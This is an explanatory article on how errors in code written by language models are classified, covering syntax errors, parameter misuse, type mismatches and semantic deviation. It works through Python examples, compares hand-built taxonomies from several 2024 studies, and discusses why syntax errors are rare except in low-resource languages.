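# Error taxonomies for code written by language models: syntax errors, parameter misuse, type mismatches and semantic deviation

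## What kinds of error can generated code contain?

Code-generating language models turn a description of a task, usually in ordinary English, into source code. Some of that code fails, and an error taxonomy sorts the failures into categories. A simple count of failures would not distinguish a missing bracket, which can be fixed with one keystroke, from a wrongly computed average, which someone has to notice before it can be fixed.

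Most discussion of errors in generated code focuses on four categories. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the programming language, so the machine cannot parse the text as a program. Parameter misuse means calling a function with arguments that are missing, extra, misnamed, out of order or wrong in value. It is a kind of API misuse, where the API is the set of functions, classes and parameters that a library or platform offers to programmers. A type mismatch occurs when a value of one data type is used where the program needs another, such as text in place of a number. Semantic deviation occurs when code is valid and runs but does not do what the task requires.

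### From task description to test result

In the usual experiment, a researcher gives the model a task description, often with the first line of the function to write, and the model returns code. An evaluation program then runs unit tests, each of which calls the function with a known input and compares the result with a known answer. The code counts as correct if it passes every test.

HumanEval and MBPP are two widely used sets of such tasks. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025) lists 164 function completions in HumanEval and 500 code-generation instructions in MBPP, all in Python. Scores are often given as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all its tests. Python is also the most studied language in the wider literature. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to 126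 studies published up to June 2026, found that almost half of the studies that named a language looked at Python, with Java next at 27%.

Between the model's output and the verdict, a program can fail at several points.

Python parses the whole file before it executes any line, so a syntax error such as an unclosed bracket stops every function in the file from running, including the correct ones.

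Code that parses can still contain names that refer to nothing or operations that receive values they can't handle. Compilers for Java, C++ or Go catch most of these errors before the program starts, and any error they report at that stage, whether in grammar, names or types, is a compilation error. Python checks names and types only when it reaches the line concerned. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* distinguishes syntax errors, which stop the parser, from exceptions, which arise when Python tries to execute a grammatically correct statement. One of its examples, `4 + spam*3`, parses but raises a NameError because `spam` is undefined. A misspelt name can therefore remain in a Python program for years if the branch containing it never runs.

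A program can also fail during execution by dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, or calling itself without end. A crash or exception at this stage is a runtime error. The last step, comparing the result with the expected answer, happens only if the program runs without any of these errors.

Du, Wang and Wang (2025) describe much the same order in *Position Paper*, from syntax errors that a compiler catches easily, through errors that appear on execution, to failures of functional correctness, which they consider the hardest to detect along with poor code quality. This order is a sound description of when errors surface, but authors disagree about what to call the errors at each point. For example, Huynh and Lin, summarising an earlier study, list a missing import (the line that makes a library available to the program) as a syntactic error, while Du and colleagues list it under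 API misuse, which they treat as a semantic error. A Python file without its import line parses but fails later with a NameError, so it is not a syntax error on the definitions used here. Readers comparing published percentages for "syntax" therefore need to check whether each study includes missing imports.

### One task, five faulty programs

Returning the mean of the three largest numbers in a list is a small task that takes two lines of correct Python.

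```python
def mean_top3(xs):
    return sum(sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:3]) / 3
```

`sorted` puts the numbers in order from largest to smallest, `[:3]` keeps the first three, `sum` adds them and the division gives the mean. A unit test might be `assert mean_top3([4, 9, 1, 7, 5]) == 7.0`, since the mean of 9, 7 and 5 is 7. The five return lines below are all wrong, and the right-hand column shows what Python 3.13 reports when that test runs.

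| Faulty return line | Python's report |
|---|---|
| `return sum(sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:3] / 3` | `SyntaxError: '(' was never closed` |
| `return sum(sorted(xs, descending=True)[:3]) / 3` | `TypeError: sort() got an unexpected keyword argument 'descending'` |
| `return sum(sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:3]) / "3"` | `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for /: 'int' and 'str'` |
| `return sum(sorted(xs)[:3]) / 3` | no error from the function, which returns 3.33; the test raises `AssertionError` |
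| `return sum(sorted(xs, reverse=False)[:3]) / 3` | no error from the function, which returns 3.33; the test raises `AssertionError` |

The missing bracket is a syntax error, and models make this mistake. Gao and colleagues reprint a GPT-4 function whose parameter list lacks its closing bracket, along with the same Python error message.

`descending=True` is parameter misuse. It is a reasonable guess, but `sorted` accepts only two keywords, `key` and `reverse` (False by default). The division by `"3"` is a type mismatch, because the quotation marks make the 3 text rather than a number.

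Parameter misuse comes from a false belief about a library, while a type mismatch comes from confusion about a value. Python raises `TypeError` for both, so an evaluation program that records only the exception's name will group them together. To separate them, it has to check the rest of the message, where "unexpected keyword argument" points to the call and "unsupported operand" points to the data. Some errors fit both definitions. For example, `round(7.0, "2")` raises `TypeError` because it passes text where the function needs a whole number of decimal places.

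The last two programs return the mean of the three smallest numbers. `sorted` puts the smallest first by default, so 1, 4 and 5 go into the sum. Both programs run without an error because neither breaks a rule of Python. The AssertionError in the table comes from the test, and without a test no error would be reported.

`sorted(xs)[:3]` is semantic deviation on almost any reading, but `sorted(xs, reverse=False)[:3]` is harder to classify. It is parameter misuse by the definition above, because the parameter exists and False is a legal value for it but the wrong one for this task. It is also semantic deviation by the other definition, because the code runs and does the wrong thing. Someone reading the code would probably blame the parameter, since the correct program differs by only that argument. Someone looking only at the program's behaviour could not, because False is the default and the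 two programs give identical results on every list. Both labels are defensible, so a study needs a rule for such cases, and its choice of rule will affect how many failures it counts in each category.

### What the unit tests settle

Semantic deviation is counted only when a test exposes it. If the test list had been `[2, 4, 6]`, the three smallest numbers would also be the three largest, the answer would be 4.0 either way, and both wrong programs would pass. The programs with the missing bracket, `descending=True` and the division by `"3"` would still fail. Weak tests therefore raise a model's score mainly by hiding semantic errors, which makes the model's mix of errors look more mechanical than it is.

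Tests can also reject a program that is arguably correct. The task description does not specify what to do with a list of two numbers. For `[4, 8]`, the model solution above adds 12 and divides by 3, giving 4.0, while a program that divides by the number of items present gives 6.0, which is arguably the better answer. If the expected answers came from the first program, the second would be classified as a semantic deviation even though the fault lay in the description.

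Gao and colleagues cite a review by Koohestani and others that found incorrect test cases, thin test coverage, faulty reference solutions and imprecise problem definitions in HumanEval, and edge cases that MBPP's tests missed. Unit tests are still useful because they are easy to run, repeatable and unaffected by coding style, and they almost always catch a missing bracket. They are least reliable when Python reports no error.

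### Symptom and root cause

The messages in the table are symptoms, and the root cause is the mistake in the code that produced them. For `/ "3"`, the symptom and the root cause are on the same line and nearly identical, but this is often not the case.

The error message for `descending` mentions `sort()`, which the faulty program never calls, because `sorted` copies the list and passes the keywords to the list's own `sort` method, which checks them. For the missing bracket, Python marks the unclosed opening bracket, not the place where the closing one belongs. Adding the closing bracket at the end of the line gives `sum(sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:3] / 3)`, which parses but raises a TypeError because it divides a list by a number.

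Different versions of Python can also report the same mistake differently. According to the Python documentation's *What's New In Python 3.10*, earlier versions reported an unclosed brace on line 1 of a short file as "invalid syntax" on line 3. A thread on Python's discussion forum, *Provide suggestions for invalid keyword arguments*, quotes the older message for a misnamed argument, in which the misspelt `maxplit` "is an invalid keyword argument for split()". In the Python documentation's *What's New In Python 3.13*, the same kind of mistake produces "got an unexpected keyword argument", followed by a suggested correction. An evaluation program that searches for only one of these phrases will miss errors reported with the other.

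When an error is detected depends on the tools used. Pylint checks Python code without running it, and its rule *unexpected-keyword-arg / E1123* flags calls that pass a keyword matching none of the function's parameter names. It can therefore catch a misnamed argument before execution, whereas the interpreter alone would report a runtime error.

Two programs reprinted in Gao and colleagues' survey show that an error's category can depend on whether it is classified by symptom or by cause. In the first, GPT-3.5 had to check whether all the keys of a dictionary (a table of labelled values) are lower-case strings or all are upper-case strings. Its function calls a text method, `islower()`, on an integer key, and Python raises an AttributeError. The symptom is a runtime error, but the mechanism looks like a type mismatch, since the code needs text and gets an integer. The survey classes it as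 a semantic bug, presumably because the model overlooked the possibility that a key might not be text. In the second program, written by the older model CodeGen-16B, a function calls itself with no stopping condition. The survey classes this as a memory bug because endless recursion exhausts the stack, the memory that holds unfinished calls, although the actual mistake is a missing line of logic.

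Sorting errors by root cause alone is difficult because a bug's root cause depends partly on which correct program one compares it with, and there is usually more than one. For example, `sorted(xs)[:3]` is wrong if the task is to return the three largest items in any order. If the repair is to add `reverse=True`, the mistake was a missing argument, which counts as parameter misuse. If the repair is to change the slice to `[-3:]`, the mistake was in the selection, and the call to `sorted` was correct. Root causes are also poorly documented. Gao and colleagues considered separating AI-specific causes from technical manifestations, but decided against it because the studies they reviewed rarely report such causes explicitly.

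Symptoms at least have the merit that two people running the same code on the same version of Python will record the same thing.

### Error share and error rate

A category's error share is its fraction of all failures, and its error rate is its fraction of all generated programs. The two are easy to confuse, and one can rise while the other falls.

In an invented example, an older model writes 1,000 programs and 400 fail, 40 of them with syntax errors. A newer model also writes 1,000 and 100 fail, 20 of them with syntax errors.

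| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 400 | 100 |
| Syntax errors | 40 | 20 |
| Error share of syntax errors | 40 / 400 = 10% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Error rate of syntax errors | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |

Anyone who saw only the shares would think the newer model had become worse at grammar, when in fact it makes half as many grammatical mistakes. What happened is that its other errors fell faster. The two measures are linked by a simple product:

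error rate = error share × overall failure rate

For the newer model, that is 20% × 10% = 2%. Readers cannot work out the rates from a study that publishes shares without the overall failure rate.

Each error type's share of failures also becomes less stable as models improve. Huynh and Lin report that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, solved 92.4% of HumanEval. With one attempt at each of the 164 tasks, that leaves about a dozen failures. If one of them were a syntax error, syntax errors would make up about 8% of failures. A second would double that share, but would raise the syntax error rate across all tasks only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

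Finally, the figures depend on what the researcher counts. A single return line could contain both `descending=True` and `/ "3"`. Python stops at the first error, so a tally of exceptions records one parameter misuse and doesn't include the type mismatch until someone fixes the call. A person reading the same line would find both errors. If that person counts every error and divides each type's total by the number of failed programs, the shares can add up to more than 100%.

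## How do researchers classify the failures by hand?

A person who reads a failing program can find errors that Python never reaches, but first needs names for them. In 2024, three research groups published classifications they had worked out by hand, and later studies still build on them. The groups examined models released between 2021 and 2024. Even the strongest, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old, so the percentages below are out of date, though the categories are less dated.

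### Open coding, step by step

Open coding comes from qualitative social research, where people use it to sort interview transcripts and survey answers. "Coding" here means attaching labels to material. Researchers start without a list of categories and create labels based on what they read. A codebook is the agreed list of labels with their definitions.

Researchers run a model on a benchmark, collect the programs that fail the tests and, if there are too many to read, draw a random sample. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, had 1,997 failures. They wanted a category's share of the sample to be within 5 percentage points of its share of all the failures, 19 times out of 20. The standard formula gives a sample size of about 384 for an unlimited supply of programs, or 323 after correcting for the actual total of 1,997, and they read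 333.

Next, two people separately read the same small batch and write a short label for whatever went wrong in each program. One might write "forgot the empty list" and the other "ignores negative numbers". They meet to merge their labels, so both notes might become "missing corner case", with a definition and an example. A third person settles any remaining disagreements.

The pair uses this draft codebook to label another batch, again separately. If a program fits no category, they add one and recheck the earlier programs, since some may now belong in a different category. Once further batches require no new categories, they label the remaining programs.

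The last step is to measure how often the annotators gave the same label before they discussed it. A plain percentage is flattering, because two people who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each labeled 80% of failures "semantic" and 20% "other" at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa is κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 are "substantial" and those above 0.8 "almost perfect". Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

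A high kappa is evidence that annotators can apply a codebook consistently. It is weaker evidence that the categories are right, because annotators who wrote the rules together may overlook the same problems.

### Ten patterns from CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex

Tambon and colleagues took their programs from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real open-source projects. Each prompt contains a function's first line and its docstring, the short description that programmers put at the top. CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and OpenAI's Codex had each made ten attempts at each of 230 Python functions. The researchers dropped functions that depend on other code in the same project, reasoning that even a human programmer couldn't write those from the docstring alone.

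Two annotators labelled a pilot batch of 33 programs and then six batches of 50. The pilot produced eight categories, the next two batches added one each, and the last four added none. The process took about 108 person-hours.

| Pattern | What went wrong | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | code departs from the task's intention | 22.8% | 24.1% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
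| Missing Corner Case | works except on some unusual inputs | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| Silly Mistake | redundant conditions, needless conversions | 14.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Hallucinated Object | uses something that nobody defined | 5.1% | 14.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Incomplete Generation | empty function, or code that breaks off | 13.7% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Wrong Attribute | wrong or non-existent attribute of an object or module | 7.6% | 9.9% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
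| Non-Prompted Consideration | adds a step nobody asked for | 6.6% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| Prompt-biased Code | fits only the example in the prompt | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Syntax Error | breaks Python's grammar | 9.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| Wrong Input Type | right function, wrong type of input | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

The columns add up to 100% because the percentages are shares of labels, although Tambon and colleagues describe them as shares of programs. Annotators gave more than one label to 38% of the programs, so the 333 programs carry about 490 labels in all. Misinterpretation therefore affects about 31% of the programs and Syntax Error about 9%, roughly one and a half times the percentages in the table.

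Codex, the strongest of the three models, misread the task less often than the other two and instead tended to miss corner cases or do more than the task asked. In one example, it was asked to return a program's command-line flags as a string. It collected them correctly but then wrongly sorted them alphabetically. With roughly 110 programs per model, the margin of error for a single model is closer to 9 points than 5, so small differences between columns mean little. The gap between CodeGen and Codex on corner cases, however, is too large to be due to chance.

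Since a program could have any number of labels, the annotators did not compute a kappa. They report that both annotators chose the same labels for 78.2% of the bugs before discussion, but their round-by-round counts add up to 258 of 333, or 77.5%. Agreement did not rise steadily as the codebook matured. They agreed on 42 of 50 bugs in the second batch, 34 in the third and 43 in the fifth.

Part of the difficulty is that the ten patterns describe different kinds of things. Wrong Attribute describes something visible in the code, while Misinterpretation is a judgement about how the model read the task. Incomplete Generation describes how the output ended. Its printed example stops inside a `print` call before the closing bracket, so Python would report a syntax error. Silly Mistake includes code that may be harmless, such as an `if` and an `else` with identical contents.

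Some failures came mainly from flawed docstrings rather than from the model. For the task `fix_namespace_prefix_w`, researchers labeled every faulty program from every model as Misinterpretation, because the docstring did not describe what the tests checked. In `force_string`, a stray line break in the docstring made the task ambiguous, and up to 72% of the labels were Missing Corner Case.

Tambon and colleagues then surveyed people who use these models about the patterns. They sent a questionnaire to 382 addresses and posted it on Reddit, and 34 people answered. Nine worked in industry, and the rest were students or academics. They rated each pattern from 1 to 5 for how often they encountered it and how hard it was to diagnose and fix.

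Syntax Error scored lowest for frequency, at 2.03, and Silly Mistake came next at 2.35. Missing Corner Case scored 3.23 and was the only pattern that respondents rated as quite hard to diagnose. They considered Misinterpretation the hardest to fix. This fits the pattern that errors that produce no message take people the most time.

The survey gives weaker support for the percentages. The researchers compared its frequency scores with the shares in their sample, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen. They take the Codex figure as a sign that the sample resembles everyday experience, but with only ten categories, a correlation of 0.47 occurs by chance more than one time in ten. Most respondents were also thinking of a different model, since 31 of the 34 used ChatGPT.

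### Root cause and location as separate labels

*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives every error two labels, one for its root cause and one for its location in the code, which keeps the two kinds of category separate.

The researchers ran six models on the 164 HumanEval tasks, at a setting that makes the output repeatable, and collected 557 wrong solutions. Nineteen of these had passed every test, and the researchers found them by reading the code. One was a GPT-3.5 function for changing the base of a number, which returned an empty string for 0 instead of "0".

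Two authors started with 160 solutions, ran the failing tests and stepped through the code to find each fault. They repaired each program while keeping the model's approach, even where HumanEval's reference solution works differently. In an earlier version of the project, *An Empirical Study of Code Generation Errors made by Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues had told annotators to compare each program with the reference solution. The change matters because the root cause depends on which correct program the annotator has in mind, as with `sorted(xs)[:3]`. In 17 cases the model had tried a workable approach that differed from the reference solution.

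The first codebook had 7 root causes and 8 locations. When four authors applied it to ten new programs, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.37 for root causes and 0.32 for locations. They traced the disagreement to missing categories and expanded the codebook. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.69 on the next ten programs, then to 0.84 and 0.71 on ten more. Ten programs is a small sample for each score, but agreement clearly improved. Two authors then labelled the remaining solutions with 13 root causes and 14 locations, and both kappas reached 0.91. The labelling took about 328 person-hours, three times as long as Tambon and colleagues' work.

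Wang and colleagues call the location labels "syntactic characteristics". The labels give the part of the program's structure that contains the fault, such as an `if` statement, a loop or a function's arguments. They don't mean that the code broke the language's grammar, and most of the 557 solutions compiled and ran. Song and colleagues had called the same labels "syntactic errors", but copying their figures into a table of syntax errors would be a serious mistake.

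The project's data site, Purdue University's *LLM Code Error*, ranks the labels for each model.

| Model | HumanEval tasks solved | Wrong solutions | Most common root cause | Most common location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 110 | missing multiple steps | missing code block |
| InCoder-1.3B | 12.2% | 144 | wrong logical direction | incorrect code block |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.2% | 42 | wrong logical direction | incorrect code block |
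| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 18 | wrong logical direction | incorrect code block |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 139 | wrong logical direction | incorrect code block |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 104 | meaningless code | missing code block |

Missing or incorrect code blocks, meaning several statements in a row, made up more than 40% of the location labels. Between 7% and 25% of the wrong solutions from the four smaller models were meaningless code unrelated to the task, but none from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were. GPT-4's errors covered only 9 of the 13 root causes, but it had only 18 failures, which were unlikely to include every cause. Each failure accounts for more than 5 percentage points of its distribution.

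The two labels carry different information. "Incorrect function arguments" describes where the error is, and two programs with that label can need very different repairs. SantaCoder's solution to a decoding task had one wrong number in an argument, and changing the number fixes it. CodeGen's solution to a sorting task needed a new sorting rule as an argument.

Even so, the location of an error is not always obvious. One HumanEval task is to count the sentences that start with the word "I". GPT-4 checked only for the letter, using `startswith("I")`, which also counts "It rained". The wrong value is an argument of a function call, the call is part of a condition, and the condition is inside a return statement. Wang and colleagues classify the root cause as a constant value error. They also report that GPT-4 made no errors in method calls, so they presumably assigned this one to the condition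 or the return statement. Under the definitions used here, the error is parameter misuse that results in semantic deviation.

Different root causes also lead to different test results. Functions with only comments or meaningless code usually failed every test. Programs with an error in an `if` statement passed some tests in 82% of cases, since the rest of the code was often right. A program can also pass tests by accident. When asked to check whether a number is the product of three primes, InCoder returned `a < 100 and a % 3 == 0`, which gives the right answer for 5, 10 and 30.

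Wang and colleagues tested whether the labels were useful by asking GPT-4 to repair its own wrong solutions with and without them. On HumanEval, it repaired 7 of 18 with the labels and 4 without. On 84 wrong solutions from the harder benchmark BigCodeBench-Hard, it repaired 12 with the labels and 3 without. This is good evidence that the labels contain specific information about each fault. It is weaker evidence that they would work in a repair tool, because a person had to find each fault before labeling it, and the label gave the model part of what that person had found.

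### Sorting by error message, then by hand

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified 5,072 bugs from seven models. They could classify far more than the other two groups because a script did the initial sorting. They used 1,164 Python problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and from APPS+, a collection of harder problems from programming websites.

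The script labeled each program using Python's output. A message about invalid syntax meant a "syntax bug", a traceback (the report Python prints when a program crashes) meant a "runtime bug", and an AssertionError meant a "functional bug". It checked in that order, so a program counted as a functional bug only if it had no syntax or runtime bug. An AssertionError doesn't show what mistake caused it, so for those programs the script also prompted GPT-4 for three possible causes.

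Then 22 people with a software engineering background read the programs, drew up subtypes separately and combined their lists. Other annotators checked every label, and the whole group discussed disagreements until they agreed. They labelled each program by its first error, because a model writes code from left to right and an early mistake influences what follows. The two stages took 2,400 person-hours and produced 12 subtypes, plus a separate category for tasks whose description was incomplete or ambiguous.

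Dou and colleagues give their results as error rates. These are the rates on the 600 APPS+ problems:

| Model | Syntax bugs | Runtime bugs | Functional bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-2 | 0.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 3.7% | 12.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3 | 3.2% | 16.8% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 45.7% |

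Another 0.8% for each model came from ambiguous problems. GPT-4's row adds up to a failure rate of 48.5%, so syntax bugs make up about 2.5% of its failures and functional bugs about 81%.

"Misunderstanding and logic error" was by far the largest subtype. On HumanEval+, 54.4% of these errors were missed corner cases. On APPS+, 69.1% fell into a residual group where the model either misunderstood the whole problem or understood it but failed to write the right logic. In one published example, a function should turn the tuple (1, 2, 3) into the number 123. The model multiplied a running total by ten and added each element, which gives 123 here but turns (1, 10) into 20 instead of 110.

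StarCoder-2's runtime error rate is unusual. For 37.7% of the APPS+ tasks its error was "incorrect argument", which in this scheme means that the function didn't accept its inputs in the form the problem specified. Many of these problems give the number of items and then the items, and StarCoder-2 left the number out of its function's parameters because the program could work it out from the items. This isn't parameter misuse as defined here, because the mistake is in how the model defined its own function, not in how it called someone else's.

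The most consequential choice Dou and colleagues make is to classify import errors as syntax errors. This is right for some of them, since Python reports a syntax error when `from heapq import *` appears inside a function. But the category also includes missing import lines, which cause a NameError just as undefined variables do, and Dou and colleagues count undefined variables as runtime bugs.

On HumanEval+, every syntax bug from StarCoder-2, DeepSeekCoder, GPT-4 and Llama-3 was an import error. Llama-3's syntax bug rate of 10.4% was the highest on any of the three benchmarks. Phi-3 and Claude 3 had no syntax bugs on HumanEval+. Without the import category, only one syntax bug would remain across the seven models, in a GPT-3.5 program. The prompts left out the import lines, so the models had to supply them and had more chances to make this error.

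The script's order of checks hides functional bugs behind the other two kinds. Dou and colleagues' repair experiment gives some idea of how many. They gave GPT-4 its own faulty code, the error message and the list of bug types, and let it try again. It fixed 29.2% of 120 programs in two attempts. After the first attempt, 23% of the runtime bugs were gone, but another 46% had turned into functional bugs. GPT-4 may have introduced some of those during the repair, but others were probably there from the start, hidden by the crash.

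The group also ran the same seven models on 140 functions from GitHub projects that began in 2024, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Runtime bugs were more common in these functions, at 12.9% of tasks for GPT-4 and 37.9% for Llama-3. Syntax bugs remained the smallest category, at 1.4% to 7.1%.

To check the labels, five new annotators classified 100 programs without help and matched the double-checked labels 91.7% of the time. Five others, who could see GPT-4's suggested causes, matched them 84.4% of the time. The assisted group was therefore less accurate, although Dou and colleagues write that the assistance improved accuracy. They also noticed that some annotators simply accepted GPT-4's suggestions, which they call "lazy annotation". Working alone, GPT-4 matched only 5.2% of the most specific labels and 35.7% of the broader subtypes.

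### How the schemes map onto the four main categories

None of the three schemes has a separate category for each of the errors in the opening section. The table matches errors to categories by definition, so it shows where a typical case would go, but an individual program may be classified differently.

| Main category | Tambon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
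| Syntax error | Syntax Error; Incomplete Generation when code breaks off mid-statement | no category | Incomplete Syntax Structure; Incorrect Indentation |
| Parameter misuse | no category | location: incorrect function arguments | part of API Misuse |
| Type mismatch | Wrong Input Type | no category | part of API Misuse; part of Input/Output Format Error |
| Semantic deviation | Misinterpretation; Missing Corner Case; Prompt-biased Code; Non-Prompted Consideration | most root causes, such as missing condition, wrong logical direction and missing steps | Misunderstanding and Logic Error; Hallucination; most other functional bugs |
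| Poor fit | Silly Mistake; Hallucinated Object; Wrong Attribute | undefined name; infinite loop; "syntactic" labels in general | Library Import Error, under syntax; Incorrect Argument; Definition Missing; timeouts; Ambiguous Problem |

The categories don't match across studies because each group sorts failures by different things. Dou and colleagues sort first by stage, which they determine from the symptom, and then by the mistake in the code. Anyone who runs the script will get the same first label, but that label reveals little about the fault. An evaluation of ChatGPT by Liu and others also relied mostly on error messages and code-checking tools, according to Song and colleagues. Wang and colleagues record the cause and location, but not the stage. Tambon and colleagues mostly sort by cause, but use a symptom or the state of the output where that is more striking.

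These taxonomies would classify the error in the `descending=True` program from the opening section differently. Dou and colleagues would call it a runtime bug, specifically API misuse. Wang and colleagues would locate it in the function arguments and probably choose "wrong method/variable" as the root cause. It doesn't clearly fit any of the ten patterns, since `descending` is neither an attribute nor a value of the wrong type.

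Type mismatches are the hardest to extract. Half of the API misuse in Dou and colleagues' data raised a TypeError, which can result from either a misnamed argument or a wrong type. They also describe a function that converts a dog's age to a whole number when the answer should keep its decimals. They classify this as an input/output format error, a kind of functional bug, but under the definitions used here it is a type mismatch because the function returns the wrong type.

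### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues' root causes, such as "missing condition", describe what is wrong with the code but not why the model made the mistake. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) lists mistakes and the reasons behind them separately, and provides a benchmark of 202 coding questions that models had failed to solve.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair faulty programs, two annotators labeled false content in the repair and, separately, in the model's understanding of the bug. They agreed more often about the repairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) than about the understanding (0.49).

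Tambon and colleagues could not compute a kappa because a program could have several labels. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) handles this problem for compilation errors with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number used by at least one of them. If one person marks an undeclared function and a type error and the other marks only the undeclared function, the index is 1/2. For runtime errors, where each program gets one label, the two experts reached a kappa of about 0.62. The researchers then used a language model for most of the labelling.

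Labellers who did not develop a codebook may apply it less consistently. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 Wang and colleagues' two sets of labels and the code for 687 labelled errors. The models chose labels independently. Agreement among the three, also corrected for chance, was 0.567 for root causes and 0.430 for locations, compared with 0.91 for the human pair.

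The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two people had helped write the codebook, discussed hard cases and run the programs, and the two statistics differ slightly. Still, it suggests that much of the 0.91 came from shared experience that the written definitions don't contain. Location scored lower than root cause, although it might seem more objective, and the `startswith("I")` example suggests why.

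Nakashima and colleagues also let models invent the categories. Across eight sets of software data, classifications from one method, TnT-LLM, were rated about as good as the human ones and took minutes to hours instead of hundreds of person-hours. Models did the rating, after a check against two human raters. When the three models applied TnT-LLM's categories to Wang and colleagues' errors, they agreed less on root causes (0.435) and slightly more on locations (0.489) than when they used the human scheme.

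The remaining problem is that studies are hard to compare. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that many of these schemes are specific to one study, benchmark or language, and that similar faults get different names in Python and Java. It recommends Orthogonal Defect Classification, a general scheme for software faults that IBM researchers proposed long before language models wrote code. Gao and colleagues also used this scheme to merge the categories of 126 studies. Their mapping makes studies easier to compare, but it puts type errors and errors in variables or parameters under the same heading, "Assignment", so a comparison at that level can't separate type mismatches from parameter misuse.

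## Why are syntax errors usually rarer, and when are they not?

The schemes in the previous section differ in their category names and boundaries, but syntax errors are among the smallest categories in most of them. The usual explanation is that a model can learn a grammar much more completely than it can learn libraries or guess what a task requires.

Python has 35 reserved words and a grammar that fits in a single text file, and most of its rules appear often in training data. The rules are also mostly local. For example, a condition follows `if` and a colon follows the condition, so a model needs only the last few words to get it right.

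Libraries are less regular than syntax. Nothing about the name `sorted` implies that its keyword is `reverse` and not `descending`, so a model has to have seen it. There are many examples of `sorted`, but there may be only a handful for a function in an obscure package, some of them from an older version with different parameters. The meaning of a task isn't in the training data at all, because whoever wrote the task decides, for example, whether the mean of an empty list should be zero or an error.

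Grammar is also a low bar. Of the five faulty programs in the opening section, four parse.

Some evidence supports the point about locality. Bracket matching is the main rule that isn't local, because the opening bracket may be many lines back. Dou and colleagues found almost no unfinished statements or unmatched brackets on HumanEval+, whose reference solutions average 11 lines. On APPS+, where the average is 24 lines, these errors affected 2.7% of Llama-3's programs and 3.5% of DeepSeekCoder's, but only 0.2% of GPT-4's.

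The point about repetition is harder to test in Python, since every model has seen a great deal of Python code. Setting the same tasks in a rare language is a better test. If familiarity is what keeps syntax errors down, they should become common there.

### The same tasks in rarer languages

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models on the same 736 tasks in nine languages, ten times each. In July 2025, GitHub had 21.5 million public repositories in Python, 22,200 in Racket, 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit. Gleam and MoonBit are so new that the models had probably seen almost no code in either. The study counted a failure as syntactic only if the program could not be parsed.

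Syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures in Python and in the less common languages R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket. They made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. GPT-4o solved 91% of the HumanEval tasks in Python but 8% in Gleam, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain its failures in Gleam.

The models got some MoonBit code right by using syntax it shares with other languages. For example, one task asks for the volume of a cube, and the correct body, `return l * l * l`, would also work in Java or Rust.

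Learning a grammar doesn't take much data. After open models were trained further on about 28 million tokens of Gleam or 14 million of MoonBit (a token is a word or part of one), syntax errors fell below 20% of their failures. For comparison, Dou and colleagues put StarCoder-2's training data at more than 3 trillion tokens. Yet after this training, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved only 12.5% of the hardest Gleam tasks. It seems to have learned Gleam's syntax well before it learned to solve hard problems in the language.

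The amount of training data isn't the only thing that affects how often syntax errors occur. Java has 18.7 million repositories, more than any of the nine languages except Python, but about 30% of its failures were syntactic. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that this is because Java is wordy and requires many elements, such as class declarations and modifiers, to be in the right place. Another possibility is that the errors arise when the evaluation program pastes the generated function back into its class, where one extra closing brace breaks the whole file. The study did not test either explanation.

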